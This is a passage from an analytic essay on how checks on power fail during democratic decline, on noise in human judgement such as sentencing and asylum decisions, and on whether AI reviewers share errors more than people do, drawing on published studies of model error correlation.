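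Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), who include several members of the same team, acknowledge in *Chains in episodes of democratization* that the pairwise method cannot show the sequence within a particular episode. Their new method measures how much each indicator has changed since the year before the episode began. They applied it to 377 episodes in which autocracies became more open, and found that elections and freedom of association tended to improve first. The method could also be used to test the reported order of decline, but they did not apply it to declines.

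In *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies*, Wunsch and Blanchard (2022) took a different approach and found no single pattern of decline. They followed 79 countries that became democracies from 1974 onwards, tracking them up to 2020. They sorted each country's years into categories, such as "weak judiciary", where the courts are weak but parliament is reasonably strong, and then grouped countries with similar histories. Some countries lost democracy altogether, while in others the damage stayed within one kind of check. Attacks on the media and civil freedoms were central to several patterns and tended to lead to wider attacks. Wunsch and Blanchard also cite the political scientist Michael Coppedge, who found two distinct routes, one through attacks on civil liberties and the media and the other through the weakening of courts and legislatures.

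If there are two routes, courts and newspapers can fail separately, at least for a while. The 69 episodes probably understate how often this happens. A country enters that sample only after a fall in its electoral index, which reflects freedom of expression, freedom of association and the quality of elections. A country whose government captured only the courts would not appear. Sato and colleagues also left out 12 declines that were unfinished in 2021, including those in Poland and Brazil, which have since reversed. Panzano and Tomini (2026) point out that democratic erosion has spread without an equivalent rise in breakdowns.

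None of these studies reports the correlation between declines in courts, media and legislatures, but published counts set limits on it. Nord and colleagues classify 179 countries and find that between 2015 and 2025 freedom of expression declined substantially in 44 of them, and the legislature's constraints on the executive in 21. The correlation between these two declines could be anywhere from about −0.2, if none of the 21 countries were among the 44, to 0.64, if all of them were. It can't be close to 1 because at least 23 countries lost freedom of expression without a comparable loss in the legislature. A substantial decline here means a fall of at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far short of a check failing, and many of the 179 countries were autocracies whose legislatures had little power left to lose.

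### What can the last check still do?

When several checks weaken one after another, the most likely explanation is a common cause, usually a president or prime minister who wants fewer limits. But the order alone doesn't prove this. One failure may help cause the next. A government that has captured the courts, for example, may find it easier to close newspapers because no judge will reopen them. In that case, protecting the courts would also protect the press. If the leader would have attacked the press anyway, strong courts might only delay the attack. The legislature may weaken first simply because the leader's party controls it.

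Even if every check eventually fails, it helps if they fail at different times. Suppose three checks fail in the first, fourth and eighth years of a ten-year decline. At least one can still act until the eighth year, so all three are down for only the last three years. A researcher who compared only the beginning with the end would see three failures and might conclude that the checks had failed together.

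Turkey shows that a check on power can still act late in a democracy's decline, but that it may achieve little. In 2010 the government of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose party had been in power since 2002, won a referendum that changed how the country appointed its senior judges. After a failed coup in 2016, it dismissed thousands of judges and prosecutors and closed more than a hundred media outlets. A second referendum in 2017 moved executive power to the president. *Not the Exception, but the Pattern* (2026), which compares Turkey with Hungary under Viktor Orbán, describes leaders who capture institutions and write their own advantages into law.

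Turkish voters could still defeat the ruling party in some elections long after the courts had weakened. In March 2019 the opposition's Ekrem İmamoğlu narrowly won the election for mayor of Istanbul. The electoral board annulled the result, and he won the repeat election in June by about 800,000 votes. In March 2025 police arrested him as his party was about to nominate him for president, and a court jailed him to await trial. Prosecutors and judges could now remove an elected mayor.

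In Poland, the ruling party weakened some checks but not all of them. Law and Justice won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. It put its own choices on the Constitutional Tribunal, took control of public television and gave parliament the power to choose most members of the council that nominates judges. *The sequencing of academic freedom violations during democratic erosion* (2026), which compares Poland with Hungary, argues that attacks on academic freedom came only after governments had made other changes. Law and Justice never controlled the main private broadcasters. In 2021 President Andrzej Duda, its ally, vetoed a law that would have forced the American owner of one of them to sell. The opposition parties won a majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk became prime minister that December.

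Poland's institutions have recovered slowly since the government changed. Constitutional Tribunal judges serve nine-year terms, and Tusk has had to work with presidents allied to Law and Justice, who can veto his laws. His government replaced the managers of public television within days, in a way some lawyers considered unlawful. An election can immediately remove the government that caused the failures, but the judges it appointed stay in office, and a new government in a hurry may be tempted to bypass them.

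Poland and Brazil are two of the best-known reversals of democratic decline. Nord and colleagues count ten countries recovering from an earlier decline in 2025. I-CONnect's *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* stresses that Brazil's recovery runs against the global trend. The courts did more in Brazil. Its electoral court barred the former president Jair Bolsonaro from office for eight years in 2023, and its Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup in 2025. The last check to survive therefore differed between Turkey, Poland and Brazil, and a reformer could not have known in advance which one it would be.

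Erdoğan's government needed years to bring judges, editors and officials under its control, which gave others time to organise against it. If they had all relied on a shared AI system that the government could steer, that delay could have disappeared.

### Do the raters create some of the correlation?

All of this evidence rests on the judgement of experts, who may share a bias. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) found little sign of global decline over the previous decade in indicators they considered objective, such as how well incumbents perform in elections. According to *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, they also examined constraints on executives, media freedom and rights. They considered two explanations for the gap between these indicators and the expert ratings. Experts may have become more pessimistic and rated countries lower, or leaders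 may have turned to subtler methods that objective indicators miss.

V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) defended the ratings. Their tests found no evidence that V-Dem's experts had become systematically pessimistic in recent years. They also argued that the line between objective and subjective measures is much less sharp than it seems, because recording even an apparently plain fact requires judgement. For example, a researcher must decide who the incumbent was before coding a change of government as the incumbent's defeat.

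Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used easily observed facts about each country to predict its expert scores in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. They found a decline that began later and was milder than some of the original indices showed. Little and Meng replied to their critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, saying that they had wanted to provoke a debate about measurement, not to settle how global democracy had changed.

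The debate was mainly about whether democracy has declined. Whether institutions decline together is a separate question, and a shared bias could distort the answer even if it left the average about right. One expert may rate several institutions in the same country, and someone who thinks a government is dangerous may mark down both its courts and its press. Suppose a share *s* of the variation in each rating comes from the expert's general mood about the country. Then

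observed correlation = s + (1 − s) · true correlation

If the true correlation between courts and press is 0.2 and the experts' shared mood accounts for a quarter of the variation in their ratings, the observed correlation is 0.40. Adding experts won't remove the error if they all read the same news.

However, experts' general mood can't easily explain why ratings differ between institutions in the same country and year. Nord and colleagues report that in the United States the rating for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, the first year of unified government under Trump's second term, to its lowest level in over a century. The ratings for elections stayed stable, though experts who were simply gloomy about Trump would probably have lowered those too.

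The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Many of the facts that are easiest to count come from elections, and Sato and colleagues found that elections weaken last. A country could lose much of its judicial and legislative oversight while incumbents kept losing elections as often as before. Little and Meng would then find stability where V-Dem's experts found decline, and both could be right about what they measured.

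Even in V-Dem's data, the size of the global decline in democracy depends on how countries are averaged. Nord and colleagues find that the average country's level of liberal democracy has fallen 10 per cent from its 2012 peak, to about its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the average has fallen 30 per cent from its 2003 peak, to its 1978 level, largely because of changes in very large countries such as India. They count 44 countries in decline in 2025, down from 50 in 2021, and 18 becoming more democratic. Some countries, such as Turkey, are no longer counted as declining because they have become stable autocracies.

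V-Dem also releases individual experts' ratings, so researchers could test how much of the correlation comes from the raters. They could compare pairs of institutions that one expert rated with pairs that different experts rated. If courts and the press moved together much less when different experts rated them, much of the apparent correlation would come from the raters. If the correlation barely changed, it would more likely come from the institutions themselves, though experts who follow the same news could still make the same errors.

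## Does inconsistent human judgement protect against shared error?

V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for some experts being stricter than others, but people who appear in court get no such adjustment. One judge usually decides the case, and another might have decided it differently. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the business scholar Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. It can arise between people, or within one person who judges the same file more harshly on Friday than on Monday. Bias, by contrast, pushes many judgements in the same direction.

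Inconsistent judgement is unfair to the person on trial. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then the American attorney general, told Congress it was "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" that a judgment should depend on who happened to hear the case. But inconsistency may protect everyone else. If all officials judged alike, they would all make the same mistakes, and a trick that worked on one would work on the rest.

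### How much do judges disagree?

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) describes a survey in which interviewers gave 264 federal judges the same 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case listed seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record. Because every judge saw the same facts, the differences in their sentences had to come from the judges. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report that the average sentence was seven years, and that two judges picked at random differed on the same case by an average of 3.8 years. About half of the variance arose because some judges were harsher than others overall, and the other half because judges reacted differently to particular cases.

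Judges probably disagree less in real cases than in invented ones. Clancy and colleagues acknowledged that the judges in their survey might have agreed more if they had known more than seven facts about each case. A study of real sentences from 1986–87, cited in the National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025), found that the average sentences imposed by two typical judges differed by about 17 per cent, whereas the survey's figures imply a gap of nearly 40 per cent.

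The gaps are larger in real asylum cases. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 400,000 American decisions. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Court administrators assign cases without regard to their merits, so the two judges should have seen similar applicants. In one regional asylum office, one officer granted none of 273 Chinese cases, while another granted 68 per cent.

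Gaps between cities are harder to interpret, because different applicants may settle in different places. Chinese applicants won 7 per cent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 per cent in Orlando. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine refugees. *USCIS Records Reveal Systemic Disparities in Asylum Decisions*, by the advocacy group Human Rights First, reports that such gaps persisted in 2020, when the Los Angeles office accepted 18 per cent of Cameroonian applicants, less than half the national rate.

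An official can also seem consistent with colleagues overall while disagreeing sharply with them about one kind of case. In another regional office, only one officer in eleven had an overall grant rate more than 50 per cent above or below the office's average. For Indian applicants, 15 of 39 officers were that far from the average, and their grant rates ran from 3 to 88 per cent.

Judges on a panel vote on the same case, so comparing their votes shows whether strict judges are consistently strict. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* summarises a study by the economist Henrik Sigstad of more than 2,900 cases in Norway, Brazil and the United States. In up to half of the cases where judges disagreed, a generally lenient judge voted for the tougher outcome and a generally strict one voted against it. The judges who voted for the tougher outcome were still stricter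 on average.

Because judges are strict about different things, one can catch abuse that another lets through. If they differed only in severity, the others would catch nothing that the strictest judge missed.

### Five weak reviewers or one strong one

Suppose five people review an official's conduct, and each has a 30 per cent chance of catching any given abuse. If their misses are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, so at least one catches it 83 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that all five rely on one AI system that always catches 80 per cent of the types of abuse and never catches the rest. The AI system is far better than any one of the five people and almost as good as all five reviewing independently.

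The difference appears when the abuser can choose what to do. An official who discovers a type of abuse that the system never catches can commit it every day and tell others how to do the same. With the five human reviewers, he has a 17 per cent chance of getting away with it once and almost no chance of getting away with it ten times. He may also find the gap without risk by running drafts through his own copy of the system until one passes, which he could not do with a human judge.

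Real reviewers, however, are rarely independent. In the shared-draw model from the first section, a correlation of only 0.06 reduces the five reviewers' catch rate to 80 per cent, the same as the AI system's. At a correlation of 0.3, they catch 67 per cent. At that correlation, the AI system does better against random abuses, but it loses this advantage once about one abuser in six knows which abuses it misses.

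| Who reviews | Catch rate for a random type of abuse | Catch rate if the abuser knows the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, independent | 83% | 83% |
| Five people, correlation 0.3 from a cause nobody can foresee | 67% | 67% |
| Five people who all overlook the same fifth of abuse types | 67% | 0% |
| One shared AI reviewer | 80% | 0% |

The people in the third row still judge independently, and each still catches 30 per cent of the abuses that they don't all overlook. But their inconsistency doesn't help them catch the types of abuse that none of them recognises, because random variation doesn't remove a shared bias. If every judge in a country trusts police testimony too much, a defendant may get a harsh judge or a mild one, but either will trust the police too much. The analysts who misjudged Iraq's weapons also shared a bias.

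Much human inconsistency is also predictable, which makes it a weaker protection. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that a judge's gender and previous career were strongly related to how often the judge granted asylum. They add that many lawyers believe they can predict a case's outcome once they know who will hear it. An abuser who knows his judge's habits can plan around them. Inconsistency therefore protects best when he can't predict who will review him, as when a court assigns cases at random.

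The arithmetic also holds only if one alarm is enough to stop the abuse. If one approval is enough to let it through, variety helps the abuser. Suppose a company needs a permit from any one of five offices, and each would wrongly grant it 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the company has a 41 per cent chance of finding an office that makes the mistake. If all five use the same reviewer, its chance stays at 10 per cent however many offices it tries. With courts, auditors and newspapers, one alarm is mostly enough, since any of them can expose an abuse. But a government that can choose its court benefits from variety, as the company does.

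False alarms add up too. If each of the five reviewers independently accuses one innocent person in twenty, an innocent person has a 23 per cent chance of being accused by at least one of them. Inconsistent checks therefore protect the public partly by accusing more people, including more innocent ones.

### How AI compares with human judges

Experiments suggest that AI removes much of this inconsistency. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models varied far less than the people did. People weighed the rules against the justice of the result, but the models largely ignored whether the result was just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice.

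Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The versions varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. Katz and Zamir had a little more success when they asked models to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do.

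Eric Posner described another experiment in a lecture covered by the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges disagreed and sometimes made mistakes, while the models gave the same correct answer every time. Posner still doubted that this made the models better judges, arguing that law students are rigid too and nobody wants them as judges. Norton (2025), a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's view that it is a strength of judges that they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome and that they have different philosophies.

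A reviewer who applies the rules rigidly would catch an official who breaks a clear law and relies on charm to escape the consequences. Such a reviewer would be less useful against the leaders described in the last section, who write their own advantages into law. If every check relied on this kind of reviewer, a government could avoid them all by changing the rules first. Some human judges would still object, whether from a sense of justice or from dislike of the government.

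AI isn't always rigid, though. In five experiments reported in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models* (2025), at least some models took account of both a rule's wording and its purpose, as people do. Newer models have also replaced the ones Katz and Zamir tested, and may behave differently.

Consistent judgements can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses judges' average sentence as the benchmark and finds that every model came closer to it than the judges did. This shows that the models' sentences were less noisy. But if all the judges were too lenient, a model that matched their average would be too lenient every time and still score well. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that models decided more consistently than people but showed some of the same biases, for example against defendants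 facing several accusations.

Other tests suggest that AI is less consistent on complex tasks. The National Law Review article describes how its author ran each of a set of legal tasks 1,000 times on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with settings meant to keep the answers as uniform as possible. On multiple-choice questions about the law, the models gave consistent answers at least 97 per cent of the time. On complex legal analysis, the best model was consistent only 61 per cent of the time, and the worst 17 per cent. On complex research tasks, which required finding and citing authorities, every model was consistent less than 26 per cent of the time.

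These results conflict less with Katz and Zamir's than they seem to. Katz and Zamir compared decisions in short written cases, while the National Law Review test counted two answers as consistent only if both the conclusion and the reasoning matched. Even so, a shared AI system won't always give the same answer to every office that uses it.

The article distinguishes the models' noise, which seems to be random, from human noise, which tends to follow patterns. Random noise is easier to reduce because a user can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. But an official who wants permission can also keep asking, like the company that tries five offices. Asking again doesn't help with a type of abuse that the model never detects.

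Models can also be consistent and still disagree with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment that asked five AI systems whether to break a contract when a better deal appears and the other side can be fully compensated. Across more than 158,000 answers, GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 advised it 3.9 per cent of the time. Two offices using different suppliers could therefore disagree as much as two Miami judges, even if each treated everyone who came to it alike. How much variety this preserves depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

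### A defence of shared algorithms

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that sharing a hiring algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. It responds to critics of monoculture, who worry most that an applicant rated poorly by software every employer uses may never find work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job whether the firms share one ranking or use 90. Even under a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because once the first firm hires the top candidate, the second can hire the next.

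A shared algorithm could shut out a whole social group by ranking all its members last, and 90 different algorithms are unlikely to share such an extreme bias. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but point out that varied algorithms can also exclude people who don't come last in any of them. A candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no offer if each firm ranks a different person first. They conclude that either system can be more exclusionary, depending on the biases of the available algorithms. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, because the results come directly from one ranking.

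They also doubt that a shared algorithm would reject the same people year after year. Any decent algorithm considers new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. A varied set that judges candidates accurately should also reach similar results from one year to the next.

They find objections about gaming inconclusive. With a single algorithm, every applicant has the same target, so learning how to score well without becoming a better worker may be worthwhile. But with many algorithms, an applicant might do best by studying one firm's system and ignoring the rest. A shared algorithm that averaged many different scores would also be harder to game.

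Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent algorithms provide more information about candidates than one equally good algorithm. In one model they discuss, a large enough number of firms with independent algorithms hires only the best candidates. But they argue that real errors aren't independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Firms also have a reason to look for good candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks.

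Their main reply is that one algorithm can combine the estimates of many. They simulated a market of 1,000 candidates in which each firm saw a candidate's true quality plus a random error. Firms made the worst hires when they shared one algorithm with a single error for each candidate. They made better hires when each had its own estimate, and the best when they all used the average of those estimates, called an ensemble. The ensemble worked best because every decision used all the information, while a firm with its own estimate used only a small part of it.

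Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm is that it may stop people from discovering better options. Suppose everyone picks whichever of two options has worked better so far. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, nobody will try it again. They prove that, over a long enough period, several groups that don't share information are more likely to identify the better option than a single group that does. In their hiring simulations, an ensemble made better choices than varied algorithms and learned about as much. But they acknowledge that building an ensemble may be impractical, since a firm would have to ask every hiring manager for the opinion that the algorithm was supposed to replace.

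### From job applicants to ministers

Hedden and Raghavan focus on hiring and leave fields such as criminal justice to others. Their reply to the exclusion objection depends on a fixed number of jobs, but there is no fixed number of abuses that courts and auditors can catch. They also consider firms that hire everyone who scores above a set threshold, and agree that an applicant would then have a better chance with varied algorithms. They set this case aside because it assumes that variety creates jobs, but it is a fairly good description of checks on power. An auditor should object whenever something looks bad enough, so auditors with different judgement will catch more abuses between them. The fixed-number argument applies only where resources are the limit, as in an agency that has the resources for fifty investigations a year however many suspects it has.

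Gaming matters more for checks than for hiring. An applicant needs only one job, so he can concentrate on fooling one firm, but a corrupt minister has to get past every check that might expose him and prepare separately for each one that works differently.

Market pressure is also weaker on courts than on newspapers. A newspaper may gain readers from a scandal its rivals missed, but a judge gains nothing by looking for evidence other courts overlooked, and often has to decide on whatever the parties bring her.

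The argument for combining algorithms applies better here. A system that applied five different reviewers' methods and raised an alarm whenever any of them did would catch the same 83 per cent as the five reviewers. But it would have to keep the strongest warning instead of averaging. Averaging works well for ranking job candidates, but here it could hide a warning from a single reviewer. If one reviewer is 90 per cent sure of an abuse and the other four put the chance at 10 per cent, the average is 26 per cent. The combined system would also need five methods that really differed, and a government that controlled it would control all five at once.

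If a shared system sends auditors only where it has found abuse before, they too will never find out what it misses. Hedden and Raghavan note that online platforms avoid this by sometimes showing results that they expect to be worse. An audit office could similarly send a random tenth of cases to a human reviewer who doesn't see the system's verdict. If that reviewer catches 30 per cent of abuses, each abuse that the system misses would have a 3 per cent chance of being caught. An official who exploited the system's blind spot every week would have about an 80 per cent chance of being caught within a year. The office would choose these cases at random, but it could still judge them all by the same standard.

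## Are AI models more alike in their errors than people are?

Two offices that want independent AI reviewers can buy from different suppliers, but this helps only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Researchers usually test this by asking many models the same questions and comparing the wrong answers. They have seldom asked people those questions too, so the evidence that models share errors is much stronger than the evidence that models share more errors than people do.

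### How researchers measure shared errors

Counting how often two models agree would be a misleading measure of how similar their errors are, because models also agree when both are right. If two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions. If two models are each right 60 per cent of the time, again with unrelated errors, both will be right on only 36 per cent. The more accurate pair will agree more often, even though the errors are unrelated in both pairs.

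One way to compare two models' errors is to take only the questions both got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. Another is to mark every answer right or wrong and calculate the correlation between the two models' errors. The first measure is uninformative on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a contract is lawful, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. A court and an auditor need to know how often both models will be wrong, and only the correlation helps with that. But where several wrong answers are possible, it also matters whether the models choose the same one, because identical answers would look like confirmation, while different ones might alert somebody to a problem.

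### Tests with known answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the results of two public tests. One, from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face test and 60 per cent on HELM. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the figures would have been about 13 and 33 per cent. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face test and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have at random.

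Random picking is a weak baseline, however, because people who write multiple-choice tests usually include at least one tempting wrong answer, and two students who had never met would often both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that some questions are harder.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face test and 2 on HELM. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 5 points more often on the Hugging Face test and 13 points more often on HELM. They infer that models are converging on the same errors as they improve, even when different companies build them.

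In one study, 20 models rated 60 résumés against job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the applicants it ranked in the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so their rejections were not necessarily joint failures.

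Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same one of its three wrong options 87 per cent of the time on average. This seems to be an average over questions rather than pairs of models, so it may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent. In one survey of 3,152 Colombian judicial employees, about a third had used AI, most often ChatGPT.

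Manrique and colleagues also tested whether a majority vote among all 15 models would correct their errors. The vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for the average model and 90.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. If the 15 models had each been right about 75 per cent of the time and their errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

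At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct guess 98.7 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answer and that voting fails to recover it. A correct answer from only one model protects people only if someone can tell it apart from the wrong answers.

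In the same test, the strongest models formed a group regardless of which company made them. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, right or wrong, so accurate models would cluster even if they shared no errors.

Researchers also use models to judge the answers of other models, and several have measured how correlated these judges' errors are. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were unrelated. The judges shared a bias toward the label "contradiction", which they wrongly chose in about half of these shared mistakes, though it was the right answer for only a sixth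 of the items.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models from the leading companies and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on picking the better of two answers. The error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between different versions of Gemini (0.40), but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. The leading models were more accurate on this task, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that better models share more errors, although the experiment could not identify the cause.

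### Forecasters and the human figure

The most direct claim that models are more alike than people comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events. The questions came from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and were settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro calculated each error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

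The models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions on which all three were very confident and right. The correlation was 0.78. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for the effective number of independent judgements, ten advisers with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, while ten with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6. Spiro puts the three models at about 1.3, but the formula gives 1.2 for three models, and about 1.3 is the limit for any number of models with a correlation of 0.77.

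These figures are hard to compare, because every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two people know nothing about the world and each picks a probability at random between 0 and 1, and suppose half the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated, but when an event happens both forecasts are too low, and when it doesn't both are too high. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each random forecast adds a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

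0.25 / (0.25 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two forecasters guessing at random and independently would therefore score almost as high as Spiro's models. This doesn't show that the models were independent, because they were much more accurate than random guessers, and the correlation depends on accuracy as well as on how alike the forecasts are. But comparing 0.77 with zero, or with a human figure calculated differently, would be misleading. A better test would compare forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, and calculate the human correlation from individual forecasts on the same questions.

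Spiro attributes the human range to a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, which asked whether averaging the best few judges beats averaging all of them or trusting the single best one. An earlier version, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), used estimates of things like temperatures, distances and prices by nearly 1,400 participants in laboratory studies, and about 28,000 forecasts of the American economy made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Soll and Larrick's business school, describes the published paper as using the same survey of economists.

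The human range therefore describes individuals, not institutions. The laboratory participants answered privately and independently, while judges, editors and legislators often share political parties, sources and fears. The human baseline for checks on power could easily be higher than 0.3. The appeals-court votes in 2025 implied a correlation of 0.44 between judges on the same side, although that figure measures votes, not errors.

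The models Spiro used, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also date from 2024, and companies have replaced them several times since. If better models share more errors, newer ones might be even more alike, but that is a guess until somebody repeats the test.

The Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models. Spiro scored both with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 per cent every time earns 0.25. The combined human forecast scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161. The forecasters could follow the news, while the models saw only a question and some background.

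People and models may also share biases. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, human forecasts were already too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' forecasts. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of an event by about 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that models learned these biases from human writing. The comparison covers only five topics, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. If it is real, a model would often repeat the errors of the officials it advises and of other models.

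### When people and models do the same task

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how 301 people in the United States and 16 models answered the same simple naming tasks on 12 topics, such as cities, colours, diseases and flowers. Two people picked at random gave the same answer 14 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for two copies of the same model and 37 per cent for two different models. The rate for copies of the same model ranged from 27 per cent to 92 per cent, so all 16 models agreed with copies of themselves more often than people agreed with one another.

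Some participants could earn a bonus if their answer differed from an unknown partner's. The models received a similar instruction and were promised an unspecified reward. Agreement between people fell to 4 per cent, but copies of one model still agreed 27 per cent of the time, and different models 9 per cent. An office that told its AI system to look where others weren't looking might therefore get less variety than it expected. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were better at giving different answers, and a few came fairly close to people.

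Naming a city has no right answer, so the experiment measures habits rather than errors. That makes it weaker evidence about failed checks, but it also means that a hard question can't explain why the models agreed. The researchers deliberately recruited a uniform group of people, and a more varied group would probably have agreed even less.

Results were more mixed on a harder task. Earlier, 73 teams of researchers had each analysed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI systems that write and run their own code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each do this task 20 times. They compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen teams from the original 73.

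The AI systems did not all use the same method. Claude Code tried about three times as many analyses as Codex, which tried about as many as the human teams. To measure similarity, Alizadeh and colleagues listed 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include, and calculated how much the choices in each pair of analyses overlapped. The median overlap was about 0.45 both between two human analyses and between two by Claude Code, 0.55 between one by Claude Code and one by Codex, and 0.70 between two by Codex. Analyses by two rival companies' products therefore resembled each other more than human analyses did.

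A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe in at least one analysis, compared with 10 per cent of Claude Code's attempts and 5 per cent of Codex's. If immigration had a different effect there, most of the AI analyses would have missed it. The groups' final conclusions hardly differed, though. Eight of 72 human teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, as did two of Claude Code's 20 attempts and three of Codex's.

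These systems were more recent than the models in the naming experiment, and the task was closer to an auditor's work. The result suggests that AI doesn't always reduce variety, at least when it has time to explore several methods.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that whether researchers find monoculture at all can depend on their null model, the assumption about how much agreement to expect without any shared influence. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote Kim and colleagues' study.

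Two models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right, and each gets 40 per cent of the hard half wrong. Each then gets 20 per cent of the whole test wrong. A researcher who ignores difficulty would expect both to fail on 4 per cent of the questions (0.2 × 0.2). Both actually fail on 8 per cent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4), and the correlation between their errors is 0.25, even though neither model influences the other and they share no blind spot.

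Jo and colleagues took account of this with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students and questions. In its simplest form, with one kind of ability,

chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated these values from the test results, then subtracted the predicted probability from each model's actual result and measured how strongly the remainders correlated across models. Any remaining correlation would be agreement that ability and difficulty could not explain.

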